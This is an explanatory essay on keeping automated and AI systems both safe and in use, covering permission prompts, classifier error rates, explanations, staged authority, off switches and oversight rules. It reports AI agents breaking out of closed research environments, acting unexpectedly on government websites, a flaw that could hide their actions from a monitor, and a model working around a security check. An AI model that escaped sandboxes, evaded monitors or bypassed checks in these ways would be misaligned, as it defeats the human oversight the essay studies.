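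In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in development in three months. Early reports linked the September pause to different incidents, in which agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, one of those reports, adds that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

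OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before that, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs. This was a harder test than the July replay because the agents were looking for new failures. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist.

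Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

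### Why these pauses were not disuse

Pausing a system is disuse only if the pause does more harm than good. A serious incident is evidence that the system does more harm than its operators thought, and a pause can give engineers time to reduce that harm.

Suppose a model does 10 units of useful work a day but has a 0.5 percent daily chance of causing an incident that does 1,000 units of harm. Its net benefit averages 5 units a day. If engineers can reduce the chance to 0.1 percent by pausing the model for 14 days, the average rises to 9. The pause loses 70 units and gains 4 a day afterwards, so the company recovers the loss about 18 days after restarting the model. A pause can therefore be right even if the model was worth running before. It would be wasteful if engineers could make the same repairs while the model ran, and it would become disuse if the model stayed off after they finished.

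OpenAI paused after real incidents and restored access after specific repairs. At Guam, by contrast, the "temporary" inhibition of the altitude warning lasted until an aircraft crashed. OpenAI also wrote in September that its summer pause "did not halt all research", and it had moved safety work to the more secure environments first.

A stronger criticism is that OpenAI may have restarted too soon. Its September incident came about a month after it announced the August safeguards. This does not prove that the earlier pause was too short, because a longer pause might not have revealed the configuration error. But a company that competes on speed has an incentive to decide that its own fixes are sufficient.

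### Permission prompts that people approve without reading

Most users of AI agents rely on a simpler check than OpenAI's monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

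An approval rate doesn't measure whether users read the commands or were right to allow them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic notes that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to commands. But users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of an automatic classifier, an AI model that blocks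 actions it identifies as dangerous.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked the command** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed the command** | 6 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so their approval would have added little as a second check. They also became less careful, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

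The testers had none of their own work at stake, and might have read less closely than a developer whose own database was at risk. Also, Anthropic sells the classifier that did well in the comparison. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, points out that reviewing every command becomes even harder when sessions last for hours or several run at once. If a developer supervised five agents and each asked for permission 40 times an hour, a prompt would appear every 18 seconds.

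Many users avoid the permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Because most of the commands it flags are harmless, the prompt is like an alarm with very low precision. Users respond to it much as operators respond to other such alarms, except that here the dangerous response is to approve the command.

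### What a classifier's error rates measure

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage examines only those items and releases most of them. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together.

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions it blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
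| Dangerous actions it allowed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data it allowed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false-block rate in the first row is f in the earlier formula for precision, and the missed-action rates in the other two rows are 1 − h. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the filter alone would stop about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 8,500 harmless ones. With both stages, the classifier would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid about 8,100 false blocks but let through about 10 more dangerous actions.

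Even then, only about one block in six would be correct. That may be acceptable because a false block causes little disruption. Claude usually finds another way to do the work or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

The 17 percent missed-action rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

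Other tests give different rates because they use different actions. In the experiment with testers, the classifier missed 11 percent of the planted commands. It missed 7 percent of the artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, down from 12 percent before Anthropic strengthened it. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

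Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier helps, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded even without it.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and concedes in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

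A low error rate per action can still affect many tasks. If each task takes 50 actions and 0.4 percent of actions are wrongly blocked, independently of one another, about 18 percent of tasks would be interrupted at least once. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) measures errors per task for models that decide which permissions an agent needs. RoBERTa-large withheld a necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11 percent. Those tasks would fail if the system enforced the decision. Haiku could let up to 90 percent of tasks go through, compared with at most 84 percent for RoBERTa-large. But at any level below 84 percent, RoBERTa-large could be set to let through at least as many tasks as Haiku with less risk from unnecessary permissions.

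Many users will never compare these rates, because they keep the default setting. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why developers use AI tools that they do not trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year about the tools they use. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. But only 33 percent trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code in 2025, down from 43 percent a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025).

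More than 30,000 people answered Stack Overflow's newest developer survey, whose results appeared in October in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). About 17 percent used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, and growth in AI use seems to have slowed. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that nearly half said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6 percent trusted it for important decisions.

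Neither figure is directly comparable with the 33 percent from 2025, because each refers to a particular situation. TechRadar interprets the new results as growing distrust, while ITmedia describes a more nuanced picture than in earlier years. The samples are also not random. Waters (2026) notes in *Stack Overflow Survey* that Stack Overflow recruited its 2025 respondents mainly through its own channels, which favours its most active users.

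Developers can sensibly use a tool they do not trust if checking its work is quick. Suppose a piece of code takes 30 minutes to write by hand, while requesting and checking an AI draft takes 10. If the draft is wrong half the time and the developer has to start again by hand, the average is 25 minutes, which is still faster. The tool saves time as long as more than a third of its drafts are right. If requesting and checking took 24 minutes, more than 80 percent would have to be right.

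This assumes that the developer finds every error, or that the ones that get through do little damage. A mistake in a trial web page may take a few minutes to fix, but one in a payment system could cost far more than the tool ever saved. Developers may also misjudge how long fixes take. The Decoder reports that most of those surveyed in 2025 spent longer than they expected fixing AI-generated code. Some may therefore be using the tools when they would be faster without them, which is misuse even though they have little trust in the tools.

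Employers can also increase use without increasing trust. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Developers may feel pressure to use AI even when their employers don't require it. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), said his manager was not pushing him to use AI, but he would be "left behind" if he did not keep up. His case alone does not show how much of the growth in use comes from either kind of pressure.

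Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism now acts as "a critical safeguard". Scepticism is a safeguard only if developers check what AI tools produce. That takes sustained attention from the 31 percent of daily users who spend at least four hours a day with the tools.

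## What keeps a system both safe and in use?

Few people can check an AI tool's work closely for hours, so designers look for remedies that demand less attention. A good remedy reduces the harm a system does and keeps people using a system that helps them, without leading them to follow it when it is wrong. These aims can conflict. A more persuasive display, for example, may keep more operators using the system but also lead them to accept more bad advice.

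### Explanations

Jason Matheny estimated that IARPA gave up 20 to 30 percent of performance by requiring analysis software to explain its results. According to Breaking Defense, he said the requirement also took up about half of the researchers' effort and irritated them, because it ruled out the best neural networks in most cases. But analysts have to explain their conclusions to their superiors, and Matheny credited the explanations for the tools' adoption.

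If the loss was 25 percent, the weaker tool is worth more if analysts use it over a third more often than they would have used the stronger one. For example, if they would have used the stronger tool in 60 percent of suitable cases, they must use the weaker one in more than 80 percent. Nobody offered the analysts both tools, so Matheny's account cannot show whether their use increased that much. The account also covers only adoption, and an analyst who can repeat a program's reasoning to a superior may not have checked it.

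Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires measuring how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured both as people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI model about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

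In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a large language model. When the model gave supporting details, participants relied more on its answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

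An explanation can be worth having even if it leads people to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Suppose it raises the share of right advice that people accept from 80 to 90 percent, and the share of wrong advice from 40 to 50 percent. If the tool is right nine times in ten, people accept nine more pieces of right advice and one more piece of wrong advice in every 100 cases. The explanation helps unless following wrong advice does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it might in a decision to fire a missile.

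Explanations are more useful when they make an error easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Isolation software could report that a laptop had sent 40 gigabytes to a particular address, which a technician can look up, instead of "unusual network behaviour".

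Peters and Visser cite a review that found mixed results on whether explanations raise trust, and in some studies trust fell. One possible reason is that explanations reveal faults that users would otherwise have missed. A buyer who judges an explanation by how much it raises trust would count such an explanation as a failure, although it may prevent harm.

Explanations may benefit people other than the operators. After security analysts at Sandia largely ignored the new display, Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed the people who maintained the model and found them more interested in questioning its output. Their work includes looking for wrong predictions, working out what each misclassified file really was, and deciding whether to add the case to the training data. An explanation that helps them correct the model reduces errors for every analyst, including those who never open the explanation.

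### Letting operators adjust the system

People may also accept an imperfect system more readily if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast high school students' scores on a standardised mathematics test, and could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

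Only 32 percent of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a further experiment, about 70 percent chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles, compared with 47 percent of those who could not change them.

A small amount of control therefore increased use nearly as much as a larger amount did, and it limited the damage from bad adjustments. A person who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles cannot make it much worse. But the experiments measured participants' willingness to use a forecasting model, and a bad adjustment could cost them only part of a small bonus. An operator's adjustment to a security or weapon system could do much more harm.

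Designers can limit that harm by deciding in advance which settings operators may change. Hobbs and colleagues suggest offering several modes with different safety margins, because the acceptable risk may differ between space missions. A company could likewise let technicians exempt the backup server from automatic isolation only during the nightly backup. This would remove the false alarm that annoys them most. An intruder who learned about the exemption could copy files from that server at night, so the software should still report suspicious activity there.

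### Warnings that state their confidence

A graded warning, also called a likelihood alarm, shows the operator how likely the threat is to be real, whereas an ordinary alarm only sounds or stays silent. Peters and Visser list graded warnings among the methods earlier researchers recommended for preventing overtrust, along with showing people a system's past performance and examples of its failures.

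Grading alarms by likelihood can make the same detector more useful. System A in the earlier example produces about 110 alarms in 10,000 events, and about 10 of them are right. Suppose it labels 10 alarms "likely", of which seven are right, and the other 100 "possible", of which three are right. Staff can respond to likely alarms at once, because 70 percent are real, and check the possible ones when they have time. If they learned to ignore the possible alarms, they would still miss three of the ten threats the system detected.

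Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded and ordinary alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, in which participants responded to alarms while doing another task. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more often, and did better at both tasks. When they could check the underlying data, checking made them worse at the other task with ordinary alarms but not with graded ones. This is consistent with grading helping them decide which alarms to check.

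The benefit is uncertain in other settings. In experiments with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for a three-level alert over a two-level one. An extra level takes time to interpret, and it helps only if the operator would respond differently to it.

The system's stated confidence also has to match its accuracy. If only 40 percent of the alarms marked "70 percent likely" are real threats, the label encourages overreliance, as confident wording did in Malamas and Koutras's study. Staff can test the labels by recording each alarm's outcome and comparing the share of real threats with the stated figure.

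### Raising a system's authority in stages

A company can give a system more authority as evidence of its reliability accumulates. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes three relationships between a person and an automated decision. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance.

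System B, the more cautious isolation software in the earlier example, could pass through these arrangements after an initial observation period. It catches 85 percent of threats, with a precision of 46 percent. The conditions here are invented and apply only to laptops.

| Stage | What the software does | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | It records which laptops it would isolate, and staff work as before. | It catches at least 34 of 40 planted test attacks and wrongly flags no more than 20 laptops in 10,000 events. | – |
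| Recommend | It recommends isolation, and an analyst decides. | It wrongly recommends isolation no more than 15 times in 10,000 events, and analysts reject at least 8 of 10 deliberately wrong recommendations. | It catches fewer than 28 of 40 planted attacks. |
| Take reversible action | It isolates a laptop at once, but reconnects it after 30 minutes unless an analyst confirms the threat. | At 95 percent confidence, its precision is above 33 percent. | It wrongly isolates more than 20 laptops in 10,000 events, or five within an hour. |
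| Act alone | It keeps the laptop isolated until somebody releases it. | – | Fewer than 10 of its last 30 isolations were right, its supplier changes the model, or staff stop monitoring its results. |

Staff use planted attacks to measure the hit rate, the share of attacks the system catches, because real intrusions are too rare to give a quick estimate. They have to count false actions during ordinary activity, because a trial full of attacks would overstate precision, the share of the system's actions that are correct.

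The deliberately wrong recommendations test whether the analysts can tell real threats from false ones, which they must still do when the software starts to take reversible actions. If they approve almost everything, the company cannot count their approval as a safeguard. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in an opinion essay, *Losing the Loop*, that as a system gains authority and people go from making decisions to supervising, they question it less. The company should therefore repeat the test each time it gives the software more authority.

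The 33 percent condition comes from the formula for automatic action. Suppose analysts confirm 80 percent of real threats within 30 minutes, stopping a threat is worth 100 units, and wrongly isolating a laptop until morning costs 10 units more than isolating it briefly. The required precision is then 10 ÷ (0.2 × 100 + 10), or 33 percent. After 20,000 events, the software might have been right in 17 of 37 isolations, or 46 percent. The true figure could be from about 29 to 63 percent, which extends below 33 percent, so the company should wait. If the software had been right in 51 of 111 isolations after 60,000 events, the range would be about 36 to 56 percent, and the software could move up.

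System B should continue only to recommend isolating the order server, even after it begins to act alone on laptops. In the earlier example, acting alone on that server required a precision of more than 50 percent.

A condition for moving back must be strict enough to catch a real deterioration but not so strict that bad luck triggers it. System B wrongly isolates about 10 laptops in 10,000 events, and the limit is 20. If the mistakes were independent, System B would exceed the limit by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 batches of 10,000 events. If its false-alarm rate tripled, it would exceed the limit in about 96 percent of batches.

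Moving back one stage also preserves more of the system's value than switching it off. In the example, automatic isolation is worth about 840 units per 10,000 events, while recommendations are worth about 425 if analysts act in time on half of the real threats. But the software protects nobody during the observation stage, so keeping it there after it has met the conditions is in effect disuse.

Somebody has to collect the results after the system is in service, or nobody will know when to move it back. The US military may not always do this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report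 shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent the rest. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

Updates create a similar problem. According to Hobbs and colleagues, NASA qualifies a spacecraft design once, however many units it builds, unless the design changes. But suppliers may change an AI model every few months, and the old version's record is then only partial evidence about the new one. Restarting at observation after every update would be safe but would leave the company without automatic protection for much of the year. In the example, a changed model goes back only one stage, where its mistakes are easy to reverse.

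### Limits on what a system can do

A designer can also limit the harm from a complex system without making it more reliable. Hobbs and Li describe "run time assurance", in which a simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks the output of a controller they cannot fully verify. If the output would break a safety rule, the monitor changes it. They consider this the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term. The F-16's collision avoidance system works this way, except that the controller it overrides is a human pilot.

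The rule for isolation software might limit it to isolating five laptops an hour without a person's approval. If a software update made a hundred laptops look infected, the limit would prevent 95 of the false isolations. It would also slow the response to a real attack that infected 50 laptops at once. Staff could raise the limit during such an attack, but only if somebody was on duty.

The limit does not depend on anyone's trust in the detector, and it makes the worst outcome easier to predict. That may persuade a cautious manager to leave the software on. But the monitor must be reliable and must not interfere too often, or staff will want to disable it as well. The designers of Auto-GCAS used a nuisance budget to avoid this.

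### Should operators be able to switch a system off?

The simplest way to prevent disuse is to remove the off switch. Without one, controllers at Guam could not have lost the altitude warning, and the officer on INS Hanit could not have disabled its missile defence. Removing the switch would also prevent an attacker with an operator's access from turning the system off.

The weakness of removing the off switch is that the operator can no longer stop bad logic. Suppose system B is worth 840 units in a normal batch of 10,000 events, but in one batch out of 20 an unforeseen fault makes it lose 5,000 units. Without an off switch, it is worth about 548 units per batch on average. Now suppose a switch lets staff cut the loss from the fault to 500 units. If they leave the system on for 95 percent of normal operation, it is worth about 733 units per batch. If they leave it on for only 60 percent,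 it is worth about 454. Removing the switch is better only if staff would otherwise leave the system on for less than about 72 percent of normal operation.

The calculation also assumes that staff without a switch would keep using the system. They might instead uninstall it, disconnect its power or refuse to buy it. A proper switch can at least put the system into a safe state, which disconnecting the power may not do.

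Restricting the off switch is usually better than removing it. A designer can provide separate switches for separate functions, so that a problem with servers does not end protection for laptops. The system can notify a supervisor when someone turns it off, which would have told Hanit's captain that his ship was undefended. It can also turn itself back on after a fixed time unless someone extends the shutdown. At Guam, with a monthly limit, keeping the "temporary" inhibition in place until the crash would have required about 30 renewals. These restrictions must not delay an emergency stop, so the operator should be able to act first and explain afterwards.

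Because an AI agent can use software tools, it also needs a stop control that runs outside the systems it can change. OpenAI's long-running model worked around a security check that blocked it. A stop control that the agent could alter or evade would give operators false confidence.

### US Directive 3000.09

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons requires an off switch but leaves open how much people must do before a weapon fires. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, although Annett and Giordano describe it as mandating human involvement in all engagements. It determines which systems need extra review by senior officials, before development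 and again before use, but it does not ban any particular kind of weapon, as Lawfare points out.

Several requirements address harmful errors. Testers must show that a system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

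Other requirements in the directive could help operators rely on a weapon when they should. The weapon's controls must show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A display that met these requirements might have warned the Patriot director in 2003 that bringing launchers to ready would let them fire automatically. But the directive sets no limit on nuisance alarms and does not require commanders to record when or why crews switch a weapon off.

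The directive exempts weapons from the extra review if they defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and they select only materiel targets, such as missiles. The exemption exists because a person cannot approve each interception in time. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to isolation software on a military network.

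The policy may have changed since. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) says the Pentagon had 90 days to do so and must review the directive every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September.

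The military's separate doctrine on choosing targets already points towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. In Hobbs and Li's terms, people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts may both be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future.

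### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to civilian systems and excludes those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

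As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

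When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This reduces errors only if each person checks independently. The second confirmation adds little if both usually accept what the system shows them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

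Article 14 names overreliance as a danger but not disuse, because its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from AI systems. A hospital that bought a good diagnostic tool and never used it would not breach the article, even if patients suffered. An organisation that wants to prevent disuse has to add its own measures, such as recording how often staff override the system and how often they were right.

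Companies also have longer to comply with the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to begin applying in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, a supplier can sell many of these systems in the EU without meeting Article 14, although other laws on product safety, data protection and employment may still require some human control.
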